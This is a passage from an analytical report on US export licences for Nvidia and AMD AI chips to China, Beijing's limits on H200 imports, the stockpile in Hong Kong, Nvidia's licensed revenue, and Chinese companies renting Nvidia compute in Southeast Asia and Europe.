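6. Nvidia ships the chips to China, where the buyer also needs Beijing's permission to import them.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the buyer, the seller or the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that used it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

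Several of the conditions protect American customers. Nvidia has to certify that sales to China won't delay any US order for its advanced chips, including newer models, and won't take factory capacity away from US users. Selling existing H200s wouldn't conflict with the second promise, but making more could, because TSMC produces the H200 and Blackwell with closely related processes.

The US also limits the volume of exports. The total TPP of a chip model exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total TPP of the same model shipped to customers in the United States, counted from the model's launch to the date of the application. All H200s have the same TPP, so Nvidia can export at most half as many to China and Macau as American customers have received. Counting from the launch makes the limit generous at first, but it will rise very little once American customers have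 moved on to newer chips.

The conditions on buyers mainly restrict who can use the chips. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. No company on the Entity List, the US government's main trade blacklist, may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, Nvidia must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

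A buyer that runs a cloud business must also promise not to share the weights (parameters) of models trained on the chips with anyone the licence application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its models. Taken literally, this condition would stop it from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s.

It's hard to see how BIS would detect a breach of these promises. Most of the information Nvidia gives it comes from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule doesn't provide for inspections in China after delivery. The laboratory tests check the type of chip before export, so they can't show who uses it afterwards.

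### How the government collects its 25 percent

The government collects the money through a tariff, not through the January rule itself. The tariff was imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows the president to tax imports on national security grounds. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff increase came at the same time as the rule and used the same performance thresholds. Chips imported for American data centres are exempt, so the tariff falls mostly on chips that will leave the country again. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes routing the chips through the United States as a way to collect this money.

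A tariff on imports is easier to defend legally than the 15 percent share of H20 revenue, since the Constitution allows taxes on imports but not on exports. But these chips enter the United States only because the rule requires them to pass through on their way to China. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, called the arrangement an unconstitutional export tax in a letter of 12 November 2026 to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. They told the administration to preserve its records and opened an investigation, according to *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*, a timeline by the news aggregator Semblen.

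### The licences BIS granted

The Export Control Reform Act normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast used his powers as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to publish the records for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the act. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved about 26 percent of them. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868.

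The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, has figures for four of the buyers:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | about 608,000 | 69% |

ByteDance was one of about ten Chinese firms that had approval by July, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

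In six months, BIS approved roughly as much computing power for China as Huawei, the country's largest chip designer, produces in a year. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would come to about 880,000 H100e, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total production in 2026. The comparison is approximate because the total includes AMD chips, which may be stronger or weaker than the H200.

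However, a licence permits a sale up to a certain quantity but doesn't require anyone to complete it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries in the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that the number of H200s shipped so far was trivial.

The other 2.5 million chips should not count as refusals either, since some of the applications may still have been pending. The volume limit might also have ruled out part of the demand. If all 3.4 million chips had been one model, US customers would have needed to receive 6.8 million of it first.

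The choice of buyers caused most of the controversy. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr cites a Bloomberg Law report that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, though Tencent had been on it since January 2025. The January rule excludes military end users as BIS's own regulations define them and doesn't refer to the Defense Department's list, so BIS could approve a company on that list. The committee also said that some of Nvidia's requests involved possible fronts for chip smuggling.

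### Pressure on BIS staff

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review licence applications submitted to BIS and recommend refusal. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee whose chair, a Commerce Department official, makes the decision. A department that objects can appeal to a higher committee, which votes, and from there to cabinet level and finally to the president. Commerce can therefore approve a sale over another department's objection, as long as that department doesn't appeal.

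In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had used this position to speed up H200 sales. Three people with knowledge of the matter said he had pressured staff in recent months to approve the sales faster. In *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that two of them said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Her account includes no reply from Kessler or the Commerce Department.

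The records that Mast released don't show whether this is true, because they end in May and the sources were describing the months before November. An approval rate of about a quarter for the earlier period suggests that BIS wasn't simply granting whatever companies asked for, but it doesn't show how staff reached each decision.

Other reports describe a similar reluctance at the top of the Commerce Department to restrict Nvidia. According to sources cited in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), Lutnick repeatedly stalled the curbs even though Trump had approved them three times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the Pentagon and two other agencies had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a company under investigation over chip smuggling, on the Entity List, but that "Commerce has the pen". Trump said that Lutnick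 might have delayed the listing to avoid a confrontation with China. When the government tightened its rules on overseas data centres in November, the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text, although BIS normally writes export rules.

The Senate Banking Committee then called Lutnick to testify. He agreed to appear on 10 December but withdrew. *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to compel him to testify. Scott also ordered that documents relating to Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro be preserved. On 2 December, Lutnick said he would testify in public on 17 December and had nothing to hide.

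### The licences after Nvidia stopped shipping

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Several things could have contributed to the decision. Huang had resigned five days earlier, the government had issued its new rule on overseas data centres the day before, and H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back import approvals.

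The H200 licences were probably still valid in early December. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, describes the halt as Nvidia's own decision, made while it still had permission to sell. Semblen's timeline, which runs to 3 December, includes the November rule, new blacklistings and the dispute over Lutnick's testimony, but no revocation or suspension of the licences. Congress and the press were following the issue closely and would probably have noticed a revocation on that scale, though BIS could have sent letters to individual exporters without announcing them.

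An export licence is generally valid for four years. If the existing ones stand, Nvidia could resume shipping up to the approved quantities without a new application. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence at any time without notice, so the administration could end the trade without writing a new rule. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, on 23 November.

On 24 November, after the halt, the Commerce Department added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, to the Entity List, along with Megaspeed and six related entities. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said it would challenge it. Alibaba itself isn't on the list and can still apply for H200s, but the January rule would require it to keep Apex from using them, even remotely.

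## Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases and the chips delivered

A US licence lets Nvidia ship chips to China, but the buyer also needs Beijing's consent. Since the summer of 2025, that consent has usually been harder to get than the licence. BIS had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China by May 2026, but judging by Nvidia's revenue, Chinese customers had bought only around 100,000 H200s by late October.

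### Warnings, advice and customs checks

Beijing's campaign began with the H20. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales of the chip, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain the chip's alleged security risks and published a notice of the meeting. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips and suggested that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door.

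Officials then told Chinese AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). The companies largely followed this advice. Nvidia had earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in 2024. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it sold only about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. Nvidia's total revenue for that quarter was $57 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Nvidia attributed the lack of large H20 orders to geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

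Brookings writes that Nvidia sold no H20s after Washington allowed sales again. That is right only if the $50 million in sales came from customers outside China, but the difference is small. Nvidia stopped making the chip, and Huang later told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had also told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case. A company that paid for its own data centre could still use Nvidia chips if it could get them.

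In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers had stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports. In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs authorities had told agents the H200 was not allowed into the country. Companies that still bought the chips therefore risked paying for them and not receiving them.

The summons is the only one of these measures that is public. The purchase advice, the customs instructions, the rule for state-funded data centres and the later H200 permissions are known only from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. In November 2026, two of the ministries involved did not respond to Reuters' questions about H200 imports. When the first permissions became known in July, a Chinese embassy spokesperson said only that China's position on US chip exports had been consistent.

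Private instructions let Beijing make an exception for one company without changing a rule for all of them, and reverse itself without admitting it. A published ban on American chips would also be easier to challenge at the World Trade Organization, where China lost a case in 2012 over its exclusion of foreign payment card companies. The lack of a written rule makes Nvidia's sales in China very hard to forecast. Kress, then the company's chief financial officer, told investors in May 2026 that she didn't know whether China would allow any H200s in.

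### Permission to buy some H200s

By mid-May 2026, five months after Trump's announcement, Chinese companies had not bought any H200s, although ten of them had US approval. After meeting Xi that month, Trump said China had chosen not to buy the chips because it wanted to develop its own.

Beijing changed its position in the summer. On 8 July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s. Each company has to tell officials how many chips it needs and why (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026), and show why it can't use a Chinese chip instead (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026). Feng's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, had its own source for the plan.

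Beijing permitted the Nvidia purchases for use in training. It wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning agency, decides on each purchase separately.

Officials had not settled on a total in July, but it might be less than 200,000 chips. That many H200s would equal about 23 percent of the computing power Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. The total would be small compared with the largest American sites. The Straits Times notes that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips. If those were B200s, they would equal about a million H100e.

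Kessler told Congress on 14 July that the number of chips shipped was trivial. According to Quaggin, he was counting deliveries to both mainland China and Hong Kong. The first sizeable deliveries came to light in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks. Those 20,000 chips equal about 2 percent of Huawei's yearly output.

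Other companies later received similar amounts. One of Reuters' sources said in November that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s over the previous few months. If "several" means four or five, they received 40,000 to 50,000 chips in total, or 20% to 25% of the 200,000 discussed in July.

### Why most of the chips stayed in Hong Kong

As a condition of the August permissions, Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their US-licensed chip allowance outside the mainland and directed them towards Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the same condition. The Financial Times put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, though the licence records released in November show 150,000 for Tencent.

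Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs border, so chips can arrive there without permission to enter the mainland. US export rules treat it as Chinese territory, so an H200 sent there still needs a licence. Once the chip is running in Hong Kong, a company's engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou can use it over a network, much as they would use one in Malaysia.

Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run the H200s, which is plausible given how much they use. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so one company's allowance of 100,000 would need up to 70 megawatts, plus power for the rest of each server and the cooling. If all ten approved companies installed 100,000 each, the chips alone would draw up to 700 megawatts, about four times the power supply for all the computers at Huawei's Horinger site. Hong Kong also has little spare land for data centres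 and the substations they would need.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters. AsiaOne says this was because Beijing had still not approved large imports to the mainland. Hong Kong's lack of electricity to run the chips probably made the problem worse, since Chinese companies could otherwise have used many of them there without waiting for import approval.

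The stored chips have about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026, but nobody can use them until they are installed. Even if Beijing had let in the full 200,000, at least 400,000 would have stayed in the warehouses.

The stockpile is also much larger than Nvidia's recorded sales. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would have brought in $15 billion, over six times the revenue Nvidia reported from licensed sales to China in the quarter ending in October. Most of the chips therefore probably still belonged to Nvidia or had not yet been recorded as sold for some other reason. This fits a report from August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers. If Kessler's testimony was accurate, nearly all the chips in Hong Kong arrived after the middle of July.

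Three of Reuters' sources said that intermediaries had also brought small quantities of chips into the mainland by indirect routes. Prices on this unofficial market showed strong demand. At the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

### What Nvidia earned from licensed sales

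Nvidia's accounts are more reliable evidence than the press reports because the company has to report its revenue accurately to investors. They show that sales started late, were substantial for one quarter and then stopped. The table covers Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China. The last column is based on an assumed price of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip, and the figure for July is an upper limit.

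| Quarter ending | Revenue from China | Share of data-centre revenue | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | None | 0% | None |
| July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion | Under 1% | Under 36,000 |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2.2% | 75,000–96,000 |
| January 2027 (forecast) | None | 0% | None |

*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia shipped the first H200s to China in the quarter to 26 July, and that they brought in less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. Reuters puts licensed sales to China in the next quarter at $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. A year earlier, Huang had estimated that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia. Four quarters at $2.4 billion would come to less than a fifth of that.

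Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the H200, so the number of chips is an estimate. Prices on the unofficial market give a rough check. If a server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan in late 2025, a third of its price a year later, that was roughly $37,000 per chip. That figure includes the rest of the server and the seller's profit, so Nvidia's own price was probably lower. At $37,000 per chip, the October quarter's revenue would represent about 65,000 chips, and at a lower price it would represent more. The count would be lower if Nvidia passed the 25 percent tariff on to its customers, or if some of the revenue came from other server parts.

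At the prices assumed in the table, the chips sold in that quarter equal about 34 to 44 percent of Huawei's average quarterly output in H100e. They are a sizeable supplement for the companies that received them, especially since the H200 has more memory bandwidth than any current Ascend. But these sales took place in only one quarter, and adding the upper limit for July brings the total to at most about 130,000 chips, or 15 percent of Huawei's annual output.

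These sales figures are higher than the deliveries that journalists have counted on the mainland. Smaller buyers may account for some of the difference. Other chips may have gone to customers who had to leave them in Hong Kong. If so, Chinese companies had less computing power available than the revenue suggests.

### The halt in November

Kress gave no reason for the halt in shipments. Harvey Jones, the chairman of Nvidia's board, came closest to explaining it. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". In a transcript of the call published by the Chinese news service Cailian, Jones also said that the board had set up a committee that morning to oversee national security and export controls and to work more closely with the US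 government.

These remarks suggest that pressure from Washington contributed to the halt, but Jones didn't say that it was the cause. Beijing's limits gave Nvidia a separate reason to stop, since there was little point in adding to the chips already in Hong Kong.

Stopping also cost Nvidia little. Kress said on the same call that customers elsewhere were renewing rental contracts for Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, so the company could probably find other buyers for its H200s. Nvidia expected total revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter without any licensed Hopper sales to China.

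A forecast of zero doesn't by itself prove that sales will stop. In August, Nvidia also assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the coming quarter, because it was leaving out sales it couldn't count on, and then sold $2.4 billion worth. The November forecast is stronger evidence because Kress added that shipments had already ended, but Huang's return six days later may have made a resumption more likely.

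### Orders for weaker Nvidia chips

Kress's statement covered only licensed Hopper chips. Nvidia can also sell China weaker chips that comply with the export rules, and these sales could exceed those of H200s. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is nearly 15 times Nvidia's revenue from licensed Hopper chips in its October quarter.

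Each card is much less powerful than an H200. If it stays below the main US threshold of 4,800 TPP, it provides less than 0.3 H100e, so 3 million cards would total at most about 900,000 H100e. The true figure could be much lower, but the upper limit is close to Huawei's annual output.

These cards have been ordered but not delivered, and Beijing could block them too. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had told companies to stop buying an earlier card from the same family, the RTX Pro 6000D. If Beijing allows the new cards in, that would suggest it is mainly limiting the chips that compete most directly with the best Ascends, rather than trying to keep Nvidia out in general.

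### Why Beijing limits purchases

Beijing has never fully explained its policy, so outsiders have to infer its motives from its actions. The July decision, for example, shows what Beijing was willing to allow once the shortage of computing power became severe.

Officials have cited security more openly than any other motive. If they believed Nvidia's chips contained a hidden switch or tracking device, it would be strange to let the country's leading AI companies train their most valuable models on them. Officials may, however, consider a small number of chips an acceptable risk. Keeping most of the chips outside the mainland would reduce the danger to domestic networks, so the Hong Kong condition fits this motive better than the July permission does.

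Brookings puts more weight on another security concern, that Washington will cut off supplies again, as it did with the H20. A company that built its software around the H200 could then be unable to buy more. This worry is reasonable and compatible with the July decision, because a limited number of chips can help with a few training projects without making a company dependent on Nvidia for everything else.

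The wish to protect Chinese chipmakers best explains the conditions Beijing set for buying Nvidia chips. Buyers had to show why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet their needs, and Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference, where weaker chips can more easily replace Nvidia's. Brookings compares this to how China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payment market while its own network, UnionPay, developed. Chinese shops had worse service for years, but UnionPay had caught up by the time Mastercard processed its first domestic payment in 2024.

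Huawei, however, already sells all the AI chips it can make and still can't meet demand, so H200 imports don't reduce its sales today. Protecting Chinese chipmakers from imports makes more sense as a policy for later years. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom Brookings quotes, argues that large H200 purchases would give Chinese cloud companies less reason to adapt their software to Chinese chips. They might then prefer Nvidia even when Chinese chips became plentiful.

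The weakest explanation for Beijing's refusal of the H200 is that it was holding out for Blackwell chips or some other concession from Washington. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip controls were not a major topic when Trump met Xi in May. When Beijing relaxed its limits in July, Washington was still refusing to license Blackwell, and the Commerce Department had recently announced that it required licences for chips going to the overseas operations of Chinese companies. A government holding out for a better offer would be unlikely to give way just after the other side had become stricter. The two governments may have reached a private understanding, but there is no public sign of one.

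The July decision was most likely a response to the shortage of chips for training. Feng cites analysts who saw it as a compromise that would temporarily ease the shortage while Chinese chipmakers improved their products. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told the newspaper that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap in the near term. The Information's sources also said that soaring demand had helped persuade the authorities.

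This counts against two other arguments in Brookings, published three weeks before the change: that Chinese AI companies can do without American chips by designing better models and using domestic hardware more cleverly, and that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the most capable models. Both may be partly true, but neither explains why Beijing made an exception for leading AI developers to train new models. The tripling of server prices suggests that there was still plenty of demand and that Beijing was holding it back, contrary to James's argument that the H200 came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already captured the market.

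The shortage changed Beijing's policy only a little. The government accepted a few tens of thousands of the chips waiting in Hong Kong, for the companies with the strongest case, and left the rest in storage even as companies on the mainland paid three times the old price. This is consistent with a government that mainly wants to build up its own chip industry, rather than ease the shortage, and allows imports where a lack of foreign chips would hold back its best AI developers.

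## How Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies that rent chips abroad can avoid Beijing's import approvals, and until November 2026 they could usually avoid US licensing too. They can even rent Blackwells. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated rented overseas compute at about 1.03 million H100e, more than any other single source supplied, including Chinese-designed chips. The figure is very uncertain because cloud companies rarely say who their customers are.

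### How a rental works

A large rental can involve four companies: a chip seller, a cloud company that buys the chips, a landlord that provides the building, and the customer. Nscale, a British cloud company whose backers include Nvidia, is unusually well documented because it had to file documents with US regulators before selling shares in New York. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) compares those documents with the Financial Times' reporting.

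The customer in that case was Spring, a company in Singapore that the Financial Times identified as a ByteDance subsidiary. In June 2025, Nscale borrowed $105 million, or about $45,600 per chip, to pay for 2,304 B200s at its data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. The loan agreement refers to Nscale's contract with Spring, presumably because the lenders were counting on Spring's payments. Neither the agreement nor Nscale's prospectus mentions ByteDance.

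In Southeast Asia, the cloud company often leases space, power and cooling from a separate landlord. Aolani, a cloud company founded in Singapore, works this way. In October 2026, it signed letters of intent for 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity at several Malaysian sites, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). Aolani will install and run the chips once the buildings are ready.

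The contract reserves a number of chips for a fixed period. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Tan (2026) writes that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have signed up for five to seven years. Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, describes a reported five-year, $7 billion agreement for about 100,000 AI chips in data centres across the region run by Oracle, an American company. That works out at about $70,000 per chip, or $1.60 an hour. An H200 cost over $110,000 on the mainland's unofficial market that month, not including electricity.

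Neither Oracle nor Tencent has said which chips the deal covers. Downing (2026) estimates in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* that the price is 43 percent below the standard rate for an H100. The low price may mean that many of the chips are older than Blackwell, though such a large customer could also negotiate a discount.

Once the cluster is running, the customer's engineers copy their code and training data to it. They monitor the work from China, and when it finishes, they either copy the model's weights back to China or leave them abroad to serve users.

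The copying takes little time compared with weeks of training. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. A training set of 20 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, takes up 80 terabytes and would take about 18 hours to transfer.

### Why renting was generally legal

US export controls were written for physical goods. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* explains that they restrict shipments of advanced chips to any data centre in China, even one that an American cloud company owns. When Nvidia legally ships a chip to Norway and ByteDance uses it from Beijing, this restriction doesn't apply because the chip never enters China.

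Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Tan points out that selling chips to a company operating there isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS had little power over who used the chips afterwards.

BIS could attach conditions about remote use to the export licences for chips going to other countries. Tan writes that BIS had not done so, perhaps because open access let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing and gave it something to threaten them with later. It was less clear whether BIS could regulate the rental itself, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

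### Dedicated clusters, ordinary cloud rental and Chinese-owned sites

A dedicated cluster is one that a cloud company sets up for a single customer, as Nscale did in Norway. It suits training because it gives the customer thousands of chips in one place for years. These clusters are also the easiest to count because they need loans, buildings and large amounts of electricity, all of which leave traces.

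In an ordinary cloud rental, the customer uses servers from a fleet shared among many customers and gives them back when the job is done. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that both companies were offering Chinese firms Nvidia servers outside China. Outsiders have little chance of counting such rentals, because a Chinese start-up may use a server one month and a German carmaker may use it the next.

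Some early rentals took place in the United States. Datacenter Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US* cites a report that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips there from Oracle. Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly talked to Nvidia about setting up their own US data centres. Tan thinks Chinese companies now prefer other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

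Chinese companies also run their own data centres abroad. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. In November 2026, Alibaba's cloud business opened its sixth data centre in Malaysia, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026).

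A Chinese company that owns a data centre abroad still can't normally buy the best chips for it, because BIS normally refuses licences for controlled chips sold to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. The company can install weaker or Chinese-designed chips, or use Nvidia chips that a foreign company owns. ServerNews writes that Alibaba is betting on replacing foreign AI chips. A Chinese data centre in Malaysia therefore may not contain Nvidia chips.

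### Known deals and clusters

The table shows the deals with published chip numbers. It counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e, the B200's value by 8-bit speed.

| Customer | Provider or location | Chips | H100e | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 | In use by November 2025 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200s | 5,800 | In use in 2025 |
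| Tencent | Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Agreed in December 2025 |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 | Planned in December 2026 |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type undisclosed | 100,000 if H100s, 250,000 if Blackwells | Reported in October 2026 |
| Moonshot | Data centre in Europe | 8,000 or more | At least 20,000 if Blackwells | In talks in November 2026 |

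INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that trains AI systems for finance and science. Tan, who draws on Wall Street Journal reporting about the company, thinks its 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. He puts Tencent's Japanese deal at $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip.

Nscale's Chinese business has grown since the Norwegian loan. It has made deals worth about $3 billion with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies, though the deals are at different stages, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* (2026) reports that ByteDance already uses Nscale's data centres in Iceland and Norway.

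Nscale's accounts also suggest that rentals have grown. Its largest customer, which the prospectus doesn't name, provided 52 percent of its $140.6 million revenue in the first half of 2026. If that customer was ByteDance, as in 2025, ByteDance was probably renting many more than 2,304 chips, because otherwise it would have been paying over $7 an hour for each one.

#### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance's largest rentals are probably in Malaysia, but much less is known about them. Oracle runs a cluster for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk calls this cluster the biggest variable in its estimate of rented compute.

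The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance also gets chips through Aolani. Aolani (2026) announced in September that it would install 22,000 B300s in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to over 48,000 chips. If all of them were Blackwells and ByteDance used every one, they would supply about 120,000 H100e. That is an upper limit, since Aolani says it serves many kinds of customer and its announcement doesn't mention ByteDance. Aolani also has a revenue-sharing and credit-support arrangement with Nvidia, which should make it easier to pay for the chips before customers pay Aolani.

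Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes the construction of a single campus in Johor. The campus had about 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024, 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October. The October figure is about two thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026 and seven times the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site, which Epoch AI tracks in much the same way.

Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips at Nusajaya and names no tenant, so this computing power can't be attributed to ByteDance. But the campus makes large estimates of Chinese rentals in Malaysia more plausible. If Aolani's planned 500 megawatts provided the same computing power per megawatt as Nusajaya's newer buildings, they would hold about 650,000 H100e. But Aolani signed its letters of intent before the US changed its rules, and such letters are much less certain than finished buildings.

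#### Megaspeed and Moonshot

Megaspeed shows why sales to a cloud company are poor evidence of how much compute Chinese companies rent. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Chinese customers could use the chips in its data centres remotely, but so could customers elsewhere, and US officials have investigated whether some of the chips ended up in China. Counting everything Megaspeed bought as compute rented by Chinese companies would overstate the total if some chips served customers elsewhere or ended up in China. It could also count some chips twice if an estimate of smuggling already included them.

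Shortly before the US rule changed, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was in talks to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe, according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for inference but had also asked about training. In July, a White House official had accused the company of remotely using illegally obtained Nvidia chips through an unnamed party in Thailand. Renting the chips would have been legal at the time if they had reached Thailand legally.

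### Estimating the total

The first four deals in the table add up to about 64,000 H100e, or 6 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate. Most of that estimate therefore comes from clusters whose size or users aren't public.

ChinaTalk dealt with this by running a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a value for each unknown from a range of plausible ones, adds them up and repeats the process many times. The inputs included:

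- Clusters for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. These contribute the most.
- Facilities with a confirmed number of chips, such as INF Tech's, which have narrower ranges.
- Data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, with ranges based on tender documents and other reports.
- A multiplier for rentals that nobody has discovered.

ChinaTalk's simulation produced a median of 1.026 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It combines ChinaTalk's guesses consistently but can't correct errors in them. If the Johor cluster is much larger than ChinaTalk assumed, or the multiplier is too low, the true total could lie outside the range.

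As a partial check, a second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from all sources based on the computing power needed to train and run China's models. Its estimate was about 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as the total from the count of chips. Subtracting the count's figures for legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-designed chips leaves about 980,000 H100e for rentals. But if the true total were up to 20 percent higher or lower, rentals could be anywhere from about 420,000 to 1.5 million. ChinaTalk warns that its method involves a lot of guesswork.

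#### Why another estimate runs from 670,000 to 9 million

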